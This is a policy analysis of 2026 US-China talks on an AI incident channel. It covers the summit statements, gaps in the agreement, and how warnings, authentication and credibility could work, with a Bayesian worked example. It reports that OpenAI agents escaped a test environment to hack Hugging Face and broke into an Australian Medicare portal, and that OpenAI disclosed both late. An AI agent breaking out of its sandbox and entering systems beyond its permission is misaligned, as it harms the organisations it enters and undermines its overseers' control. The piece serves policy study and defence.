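Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May and met Xi over the next two days. Four officials described what the two sides had agreed on AI. Bessent spoke to CNBC on 14 May, before the summit ended. Trump spoke to Fox News, and Geopolitechs published the relevant part of the transcript. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered a reporter's question on 19 May. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, who had been on the trip, spoke to the press in Singapore on 30 May, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Hegseth*.

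| Speaker | On the result | Level of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "We're going to set up a protocol" to keep models away from non-state actors | Agreement to talk, with a text to follow |
| Trump | On shared guardrails: "That could be. We talked about it." | Willingness to explore |
| Guo | The two leaders agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments | Agreement to talk |
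| Hegseth | The two sides agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together | Agreement to talk |

Guo, who spoke for his government, made the clearest statement. It shows that the two presidents had agreed to talk, which is the second level. China's announcement did not mention a protocol or non-state actors and gave no details of what the talks would cover.

Bessent promised more than anyone else. He called the coming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. He did not say whether a protocol would be a signed agreement or a routine that people follow, but he described its purpose as "best practices", which suggests something informal. He also used the future tense throughout, saying in the same interview that the two sides were "going to be discussing the AI guardrails", as quoted in The Star's *Bessent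 to CNBC* (2026).

Even so, CNBC wrote in its article on the interview that the countries had "unveiled" a protocol. The news service MLex (2026) reported, without naming a source in its summary, that China and the United States had agreed to establish shared guardrails for the most powerful models. No official on either side said that publicly. Trump came close to denying it when he told Fox News it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing, although he then said he wanted some.

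The White House published no equivalent of Guo's statement. Geopolitechs noted in its coverage of the statement that Washington had not formally announced the dialogue and that Trump and Bessent had only "kind of confirmed" it in interviews. This made the American commitment easier to drop, because if the administration had lost interest in June, China could have quoted its own spokesman and an American television interview, but not an American document.

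Explaining why China was willing to talk, Bessent told CNBC that no such talks would be taking place if China were "this far ahead of us". Lawder quotes him as saying that the administration would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". On the same day Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan, published her conditions for cooperation. She favoured exchanges on safety incidents and on ways of testing models, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Bessent was addressing an American audience and may have expected to bargain in private, but the plan he described was roughly what Cai said China would refuse.

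Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told reporters before the summit that China had used the talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States. To tell whether the dialogue was serious this time, she said, Americans should look at "who shows up for the China side" and whether technical experts were among them. Nobody could do that in May because the two governments had not set a date or named their delegations.

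### Why the talks waited until September

According to AI Safety in China, Bessent expected the talks to start "within the next four to eight weeks", but the Chinese government had not confirmed this. Eight weeks from the end of the summit was 10 July. On 14 July, MacCarthy and Schonander still called the dialogue "proposed", and a week later Reuters described it as planned, according to Asia Times (2026). The first known talks took place about 18 weeks after the summit, alongside the trade consultations just before Xi's September visit.

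Neither government explained the delay. On 17 September, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) called progress slow and reported that Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all. Senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Those doubts justify caution about a treaty, but they are a poor reason to put off talks, because holding a meeting requires no verification. Putting off talks for that reason makes more sense if the officials thought talks would lead to pressure for limits. The week before, Trump had repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development because he feared that regulation would give ground to China.

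The Asia Society argues that without agencies able to assess models, set thresholds and authorise the next step, an endorsement from two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". This may explain why Bessent's protocol did not appear over the summer. It explains the missing meeting less well, because the trade teams could already talk to each other and eventually did discuss AI. A lack of urgency in Washington, and perhaps in Beijing, seems a more likely reason. The officials again seem to have met only because a summit was approaching.

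Relations had also become more hostile over the summer. Trump accused China of stirring up opposition to data centres in the United States. Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Bessent had said in May that China was talking because it was behind. Because each side presented the dialogue as a sign of the other's weakness, an official who pressed for an early date risked making their own side look as if it needed the talks more.

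In the last days before the September summit, China's foreign ministry responded to an American debate about AI safety by accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But that same week, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article matched what Xi's government was saying in private. Chinese diplomats in Geneva had reportedly treated loss of control over AI as almost theoretical. If the official was right, some Chinese leaders had since come to see it as a danger to the Party.

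## What has been agreed since September 2026?

In September 2026 the United States and China each put in writing, in almost the same words, that they had agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but neither explained how the channel would work. American officials have since gone further in speeches and interviews, talking about exchanging methods for testing models and about "joint guardrails". It is unconfirmed whether officials held the AI meeting planned for November, or whether either government could use the channel today.

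### The first dialogue

On the evening of 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters as part of their trade consultations. They also discussed what Bessent called a US-China dialogue on AI, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site that relayed a report from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

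Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system in which each government would tell the other about potential AI incidents that threatened national security. He called the talks very successful and said the two sides had agreed to meet again, but he did not say in this account that China had accepted the proposal. Chinese state media praised the talks in much the same terms it had used for the Geneva talks, which went badly, so the praise is weak evidence of what He's team thought.

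By the end of that week China had agreed to a channel. This was quick for two governments that had needed six months to arrange the Geneva meeting. The trade setting probably helped, because Bessent, Greer and He were meeting anyway. A separate AI delegation would have needed a mandate, a list of members and an agenda, and disputes over these can easily take months.

But the arrangement has drawbacks. None of the three officials runs an armed force or a body that tests AI models, so they would depend on other agencies for most of what a government would need to know during an incident. They also have to divide their time between AI and tariffs. Greer and He spoke again by video in early November. In its account of the call, Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) mentions only American demands over farm purchases, rare earths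 and other critical minerals, and Chinese complaints about American trade restrictions. They may have discussed AI as well, but neither side seems to have emphasized it. A serious quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks, because the same people conduct both.

Neither government presents the AI result as a trade agreement. The White House placed it in a part of its summary about making the world safer for Americans, a few lines below Trump's call for arms-control talks with Russia and China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed trade fifth and AI seventh. The separation matters somewhat in practice because the presidents' instruction to carry out the results covers only trade. On AI, the ministry wrote only that "the two sides agree". Neither government named a ministry to be responsible for the dialogue or the channel.

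### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:30 p.m. on Friday 25 September. Earlier that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), who work with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". This was still strictly true after the fact sheet came out, because the two governments had only issued parallel statements, as they had in Lima.

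Beijing did not comment at first, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. By early morning in Washington it had published a one-page statement of its own, which ABC News called "light on details". The table compares the Chinese statement with the American one, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese foreign ministry, 26 September |
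|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such clause; "AI" throughout |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
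| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | The two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The two countries agree to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The purpose of the dialogue and the description of the channel are the same apart from one letter. Officials had most likely settled those sentences together. (The Chinese text came out second, so its English translators could also have borrowed the American phrasing, but that would not explain why the substance matches.)

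Trump has defended the new name by saying that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake" and that all American documents will use the "much more accurate" term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House says Xi agreed to use it too. He may have agreed in conversation, or he may only have raised no objection to Americans using it. China's foreign ministry still wrote "AI" the next day, so any agreement evidently did not extend to China's official documents.

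There is no sign that either government uses "SI incidents" to exclude existing AI, and the Chinese wording would count against that reading. But researchers generally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so some readers could conclude that the channel covers no AI that exists. Even the White House has not finished changing its wording. The website menu above its fact sheet from 20 November, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), includes "Lead the World in SI" where the September menu had "AI", but still links to AI.gov.

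The American and Chinese statements differ slightly on the date. An October meeting would have satisfied only the American wording. Few people would read "by November" strictly, to mean before the month began, but on that reading a meeting at the Shenzhen summit would have been late.

The meaning of "exchange" matters more. The wording fits a meeting of officials better than one between the presidents. Both governments tied the exchange to the new dialogue and called it the "next" one, which implies that an earlier meeting was part of the same series. That was presumably the New York session, which neither president attended. ABC News likewise reported that the two sides had scheduled "an AI-specific dialogue" for November. The Korea Times, however, took the phrase to mean the planned meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen. If that is right, a few minutes of conversation between the presidents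 would keep the promise, and their officials would not have to meet.

The White House also said the dialogue had been "established", while China said there was an agreement to establish it. This may be only a difference in style, since a dialogue exists once officials have met and intend to meet again. But a channel needs people at both ends, and both governments said only that they had agreed to create one. It did not yet exist at the end of the summit.

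Both texts were compatible with what Trump had said he wanted. Before the summit he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi sounded more cautious. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reported that at the White House he called for AI to remain "always under human control" and said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. This last remark may be why the dialogue covers benefits as well as risks. China has long objected to being treated only as a danger in AI. Still, Xi's government accepted a text that lets every company in both countries keep building what it was building before, so on substance Trump's description of the Chinese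 position was close to accurate.

### What neither text settles

Neither government defined an incident. Bessent had described incidents on the Sunday as those that threaten national security, but neither text includes that phrase. His definition would have been hard to apply, because if an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese network, an American official would have had to guess what Beijing regards as a threat before deciding whether to call.

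Experts do not agree on what counts as an AI incident either. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes both research accidents and deliberate attacks that use AI.

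These would produce quite different channels. If the Australian government portal that an OpenAI agent breached had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a call, but Chan's might not have unless the breach did serious damage. Sisson's second category raises another difficulty, because a government that had ordered an attack would hardly report it. For deliberate attacks, the channel would mainly be useful to the victim, who could use it to ask questions, or to a government that had discovered criminals operating on its territory.

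On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent's department negotiated the arrangement, but a treasury would be an unlikely choice to handle a call about a failing power grid. Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The September texts do not provide for that, or for any other way to pass an alert from whoever receives it to someone who can decide how to respond.

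The governments also did not set a deadline for warning each other about an incident. Choosing one is hard because a company may at first know only that an AI agent has accessed a system it should not have. An immediate warning would contain very little information, but a fuller one might arrive after the other side had drawn its own conclusions.

The most important omission is what a government must disclose. On 20 September the American proposal was for notification, which suggests that each side would have to inform the other. Five days later both governments promised a "communication channel". Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give the other. China may have resisted a duty to notify, or the negotiators may have thought the two phrases meant the same thing. As published, the agreement would allow each government to warn the other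 but would not require it to.

Some of this vagueness is reasonable. The negotiators had only a few days between their New York meeting and the end of the summit, and officials may have filled in details privately since. No government publishes the number of a crisis line. But the definition of an incident should be public, because the companies that run the models would usually notice trouble first, and they cannot report it to their governments under a rule they have never seen.

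Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. His argument is a good explanation for the absence of limits on models but a less convincing one for the gaps in the channel, since two rivals can agree on who answers the phone without giving up any competitive advantage.

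### What Bessent added in November

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the American plan on 10 November, in a speech at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Associated Press reported it as a speech about trade, but part of it was about AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) has the most direct quotation. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Para's *ABD ile Çin yapay zeka alanında iş birliğine gidiyor* (2026), a Turkish report on the same speech, agrees with it on the main points.

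Bessent said that the two countries had begun a dialogue, at Trump's direction, to protect both from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He said they were setting up a direct channel so that either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. He went beyond the September texts by saying that the Americans "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

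The word "expect" makes this a forecast by one side rather than a commitment. In remarks at the same gala quoted by the Associated Press, Ambassador Xie Feng said that both countries gain from cooperation and that China's "great rejuvenation" and "making America great again" can complement each other. Those remarks do not amount to agreement on testing. China's position is closer to Bessent's on human control, at least in general terms, because Xi himself had asked for it in September.

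The American offer had nevertheless changed since May, when Bessent wanted to roll out American practices to the world. In November he talked about an exchange on three subjects. The Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong had favoured cooperation on two of them, incidents and testing. He may not have had her article in mind, but his new wording gave Beijing less to object to.

According to press reports, he had also shifted his emphasis from non-state actors to accidents and misunderstandings between the two states. This was probably partly because American companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, which made it plausible that an AI emergency could start without a terrorist.

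Reports of the speech also show that the channel was still unfinished more than six weeks after the summit. According to Sputnik, the two countries "are establishing" it, and in the Turkish account Bessent said they would create it.

### Shenzhen and the present position

Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, EconoTimes still described the next round of AI talks as due that month. Two spoken American claims came out of the meeting, neither of them about the incident channel. Bessent's was about human control of military operations, and Trump's was about "joint guardrails", which he did not define.

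Trump was more willing to promise guardrails than he had been in May, but his remark at a briefing commits the United States to less than the September fact sheet did, and it cannot commit China to anything. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the promise is too vague to show whether China agreed to guardrails.

It is unconfirmed whether officials held a separate AI meeting in November. Bessent had said he would travel to Shenzhen with Trump, so he could easily have met Chinese officials there. The two governments may instead have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, as The Korea Times had expected. They may also have missed the date, since the first talks had begun later than Bessent forecast. The lack of a confirmed meeting is weak evidence that none took place, because much of what is known about the New York session comes from what Bessent chose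 to tell reporters afterwards.

It is also unconfirmed whether the channel is open. It was still being set up on 10 November, and a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff it. The two governments could have opened it since then without announcing it. A statement naming the office at each end, or a report of a test call, would confirm that it is open.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December, and Bessent confirmed in his speech that he expected a fourth meeting there. Whether AI is on its agenda is also unconfirmed, and neither September text sets a date for the dialogue after November. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by two months, to January, so Bessent and He will probably have to meet about tariffs within weeks. That would give them an easy opportunity to finish work on the channel, though tariffs would be more urgent and could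 take up the time.

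## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

A channel for AI incidents would carry a warning from the company whose AI system went wrong to its own government, and then to the government of the country where the system did damage. Published proposals deal mostly with the link between the two governments, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that the link from the company to its own government is slower. The incidents also leave open why a rival government should believe the warning.

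### How long notice took in 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got out of its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and tools. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI needed several more days to realise that its own agent was responsible, and the two companies first communicated about it on or around 20 July, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which draws on Hugging Face's co-founder and on unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The FBI knew of the break-in before OpenAI noticed its own part in it. OpenAI went public on 21 July. (A spokeswoman said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not describe any.)

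So the victim knew about the attack before the agent's owner did. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have called Washington to ask about the intrusion, and American officials could truthfully have said only that they knew nothing about it, which is also what a guilty government would say. A channel would have to carry such questions as well as warnings, and the people answering would often have nothing useful to say for days.

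The Australian government waited much longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

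| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and take the portal offline | 88 |
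| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives Australian officials a technical briefing | 95 |

OpenAI told no one in Australia for the first 83 of the 92 days it took the news to reach the prime minister's office. A better line between governments could have shortened only the last nine days, unless OpenAI had also told Washington sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had taken "way too long" and called its email to a public mailbox "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. His officials weren't especially quick either, rating the impact "low" and having no clear understanding of what the agent had done until the technical briefing, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian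 health data access*.

Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an American attack, but China would have more. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that a malfunction could be mistaken for an attack. In her essay for *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), she writes that the two may become harder to tell apart as AI systems grow more autonomous and opaque, and that in a crisis this ambiguity could itself be destabilising. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche raised the same worry about the OpenAI hacks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

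### Detection and the company's report

A company can monitor its agents while they run or search the records afterwards. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching, in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Searching costs less and does not interrupt tests, but its warnings are weeks old. Live monitoring takes computing power and staff who are willing to stop an expensive test when an agent behaves oddly. A channel meant for crises needs live monitoring, because a warning that arrives after eight weeks is too late to calm a crisis. Either government could require its own companies to monitor agents live without asking the other government.

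For a channel for AI incidents to work, companies must tell their government about the incidents. The usual model for such a channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers through which the United States and Russia exchange messages about arms-control agreements. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that those centres pass on what each government knows about its own actions. A government may know nothing about an AI company's accident until the company reports it, and Washington relies largely on voluntary cooperation. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

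"Pointless" seems too strong, because OpenAI eventually admitted to both break-ins and a government whose systems had been hacked could still use the channel to ask questions. But she is right that a company left to itself will tend to report when it is ready, and the Medicare dates support this.

Both countries have some rules on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", including theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and loss of control, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within about 72 hours, and Chinese rules also require rapid reports of serious incidents. But the two American laws are state laws, and state officials would not be the ones contacting Beijing, so federal officials would have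 to receive the same reports at once.

Seventy-two hours is also a long time when a government is trying to prevent a misunderstanding. OpenAI has announced a slower schedule for its public disclosures: six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. That may be reasonable for the public, but a government needs a bare alert within hours and can wait for the explanation. Reporting this early will produce many false alarms, but it lets officials decide which reports are strong enough to pass on.

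### The no-blame proposal

In May, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI suggested a "no-blame" hotline on which either side could flag suspected AI-driven incidents, Chen reported. Her proposal, as reported, gives no details, but "no-blame" presumably means that a government would not be admitting fault by giving a warning, and that the government receiving it would not use it to justify sanctions or a public accusation.

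The rule would also have to protect companies, because they hold the information. After the Medicare breach, Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That was understandable, since the company's agent had hacked his government. But a lawyer at another AI company who read about the inquiry would probably advise the company to report any incident of its own later and in less detail.

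The European Union has a milder arrangement. Its AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, and the European Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The distinction is still useful, because regulators can punish a company for letting an agent loose without punishing it for reporting the incident.

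Complete immunity would be a mistake. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where incident reporting helps an industry learn and promotes accountability. A no-blame rule trades some accountability for more learning, and a company that faced no penalty would have less reason to watch its agents. Al-Sayed fears that talks between states will draw attention away from corporate responsibility.

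The confidentiality rule would depend on both governments' restraint, since either could break it at a press conference. Australian officials worried about publicity even though they were dealing with a private company. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Washington and Beijing would need a similar agreement in advance, and it would be harder to keep because each would gain something from embarrassing the other.

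### Deciding whether to call

Officials need to know what counts as an incident to decide whether to call, but neither government has defined the term in public. The most careful definition is in Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which previews research at IAPS, an AI policy institute. They define an incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour puts lives or property at risk and calls for a large and urgent response.

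This threshold would keep trivial incidents off the line, but neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the Medicare breach clearly meets it. More important, it is based on the harm done. A quiet intrusion into a port or a power grid may do no harm for weeks and still look very much like preparation for an attack. A government most needs to hear from the other side early in such cases.

Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a different test for when to use the channel that officials discussed in September. The channel could cover an autonomous system's action that the other side might misinterpret as an attack, and also rogue AI that either government detects anywhere in the world. The risk of misinterpretation is closer to a channel's purpose, but using it as a test requires an American duty officer to judge correctly, at any hour, what will alarm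 China.

The two governments could remove most of the guesswork by agreeing in advance on a short list of incidents that call for a message. The list could include any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into certain kinds of network, whether or not the agent caused damage, though some messages would then be about minor incidents. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has already named energy, finance and healthcare among the sectors that need protection, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Ports and military networks would be natural additions. The list would also need a separate entry for stolen models, which can be dangerous without entering a network.

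Someone still has to choose to report an incident, and a government that learns of one may have a reason to keep it secret. When an American company reports that its agent got into a Chinese network, it also tells Washington about a hole in that network. American intelligence agencies might prefer to use the hole, and Chinese agencies would feel the same about a hole in an American network. A duty to notify the other country would settle in advance whether to disclose it. Neither government has publicly accepted such a duty, and Karson and Koh want the channel to stay voluntary. The White House would probably resist anything stronger. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

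### Who answers, and when

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American end with support from CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The State Department already runs the American nuclear centre, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American laboratories. They suggest that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, could run the Chinese end together, with either as the main host. Each capital needs two institutions because, as the Asia Society notes of the American side, no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or for risk-reduction diplomacy with China.

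They prefer civilian agencies because a political quarrel is more likely to shut down a military line. But Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, which would make sense if automated weapons and cyber defences could react to each other. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposes covering both civilian and military systems, either on a new line or by explicitly agreeing to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Ruhl's example of a military incident is an American drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea.

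A civilian channel has a weakness that these proposals do not fully address. A State Department official who tells Beijing that an intrusion was an accident may not know whether an American spy agency was behind it, so the assurance is only as reliable as the official's access to secrets. In the American nuclear centre, the director is a diplomat and the deputy is a senior military officer. Karson and Koh suggest that a similar AI centre could take its deputy from CAISI instead. It would be better to have both a CAISI official, who understands the models, and a military officer, who can ring the Pentagon and get an answer.

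The channel also needs staff on duty at each end at all hours. OpenAI's email to Australia arrived before three in the morning and went unread for almost 36 hours. Setting up a call on the defence telephone link between Washington and Beijing takes 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh, and American officials have complained that China often does not answer. The nuclear centres operate around the clock. Because Washington and Beijing are 12 or 13 hours apart, one side's working day is the other's night, so an AI channel would need trained people working in shifts, even though they would have nothing to do most of the time.

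The people staffing the channel would get out of practice if they used it only in emergencies, so Karson and Koh want regular exchanges at other times too. AI Safety in China reported that Xiao proposed accident exercises, which would serve the same purpose and also show whether a message that reached the duty desk got to anyone who could act on it. In Australia, four days after staff first read the email, executives agreed to take the portal offline, and the prime minister's office heard after eight days.

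### The first message and the reply

An early message should be short and mostly give facts the sender already has, such as which network the agent entered and when, which company runs the agent, whether it is still active and whom to ask for more. The nuclear centres' messages follow a fixed, brief format. Al-Sayed sees a side benefit in a similar form for AI, since filling it in would make governments think through the technical and organisational questions beforehand.

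The hard part is deciding what to say about intent. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, Jiang's hotline could let officials explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In the first hours, officials will usually be able to say truthfully only that it is under investigation. A government that calls an operation an accident too soon and has to retract the claim will find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

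Karson and Koh would go further and limit the channel to technical information, excluding all attribution. They may have accusations in mind, and leaving those out makes sense. But "this agent belongs to an American company, which did not intend the intrusion" is also attribution, and it's what the Chinese official most wants to know. A strict rule against attribution would leave very little in the message.

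The sender must also decide how much to reveal about the victim's weaknesses. The details an engineer needs to repair a flaw also let an intruder exploit it, and many people handle a message between governments. The sender could first share only what the victim needs to isolate the affected machines, then describe the flaw separately to the victim's engineers. The repair would take longer, but fewer people would learn how to exploit the flaw.

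The receiver must be sure the message is genuine. Governments can do this with dedicated terminals and agreed codes, which cost more than a telephone but are safer now that AI can imitate a voice. Authentication confirms only who sent the message, not whether its contents are true. Services Australia, which had received an email at a public address, spent its first working days checking that the flaw existed.

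A useful reply would confirm receipt, ask for any missing information and describe what the receiver's automated defences are doing. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond on its own to suspicious activity and that the other country might take this for a deliberate attack. If both governments say early what their machines have done, they have some chance of interrupting any escalation. But a reply also reveals what the victim noticed and how quickly. For that reason, the first Chinese reply might well be curt, and Washington should not read much into that.

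### Later evidence and closure

The evidence would follow over days. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence in its first email, and the technical briefing took place 12 days later. Between rivals, the sender's lawyers would hesitate to share an AI agent's records, which can reveal how a company builds and tests its models. The two sides could agree beforehand on a minimum to share, such as the instructions people gave the agent and a timestamped list of its commands. This would protect most trade secrets, but the receiver could not examine the model itself.

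Somebody also has to declare the incident over. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose that officials consult and review each case afterwards, within a standing body that would also write the shared definitions. They model this body on the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea, but would add technical officials and people from industry. A review might end with a brief agreed account of the cause and the repair, or with two accounts, because one side will sometimes not believe the other. Even two conflicting accounts would be worth keeping, since officials handling the next incident would want to know whether the last warning turned out to be true.

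### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI agent run by an American company enters the network of a Chinese port. Chinese officials consider an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They believe Washington would send a message saying "accident" in 90% of real accidents and, as a cover story, in 30% of attacks.

Imagine 200 such cases, of which 100 are accidents and 100 are attacks.

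| What China receives | Accidents | Attacks | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "accident" message | 90 | 30 | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% |
| Silence | 10 | 70 | 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5% |

The message cuts the probability of an attack from 50% to 25%, and silence raises it to 87.5%. These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation is (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 with the message and (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875 with silence.

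The figure for silence is more worrying. Without a channel, silence from Washington gives China no information, so the probability stays at 50%. Once China expects a call after an accident, silence looks like a sign of guilt.

Suppose instead that companies report so late that Washington sends the message in only 45% of accidents. Then 45 accidents and 30 attacks produce a message, and the probability of attack after one is 30 ÷ 75, or 40%. Silence follows 55 accidents and 70 attacks, so the probability of attack after silence is 70 ÷ 125, or 56%. With the two probabilities this close, the channel is nearly useless. The result is worse if China does not know about the delays and still expects a call in 90% of accidents. In 55 accidents out of 100, its officials would hear nothing and wrongly conclude that an attack was 87.5% likely. If notice is as slow as it was in the Medicare case, opening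 a channel could do harm.

Finally, suppose an attacker would send the message as often as an honest government, in 90% of cases. Out of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, China would then receive a message after 90 of each and none after the other 10 of each. The probability of an attack therefore stays at 50% whether or not China receives a message.

An attacker might not send the message, even though a call takes little effort, mainly because sending it means admitting where the agent came from. A government running a secret operation would rather say nothing and hope that nobody traces the agent. If China has already traced the agent to an American company, that reason disappears, and the 30% should rise towards 90%.

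### What makes a message hard to fake

An honest government therefore has to add something that an attacker would be unable or unwilling to give. The obvious candidate is the agent's logs. Suppose that honest senders could supply convincing logs in 80% of cases and attackers in 10%. Of the 90 honest messages in the example, 72 would come with logs, and of the 30 false ones, 3 would. The probability of an attack after a message with logs would be 3 ÷ 75, or 4%. After a message without logs, it would be 60%, since 27 of those 45 messages would be false. A company that withheld its logs to protect trade secrets could thus undo the benefit of its government's call.

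The 10% figure may be optimistic, because logs are good evidence of who ran the agent but much weaker evidence of what they meant it to do. Engineers at the port could compare the agent's commands with their own records to check whether the logs really came from the intruder. But an attacker would also have a genuine list of commands, and would need to forge only the instructions that started the agent.

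An offer to shut the agent down is more convincing because an attacker who keeps the promise loses the access he came for, and the port can watch the traffic stop. Explaining the flaw that let the agent in, as OpenAI did in its email to Services Australia, has a similar effect because the port can then fix it. Both steps are most convincing in the first hours. After a month, an attacker may have copied everything he wanted or left himself another way in, so he would lose little by giving up the original access.

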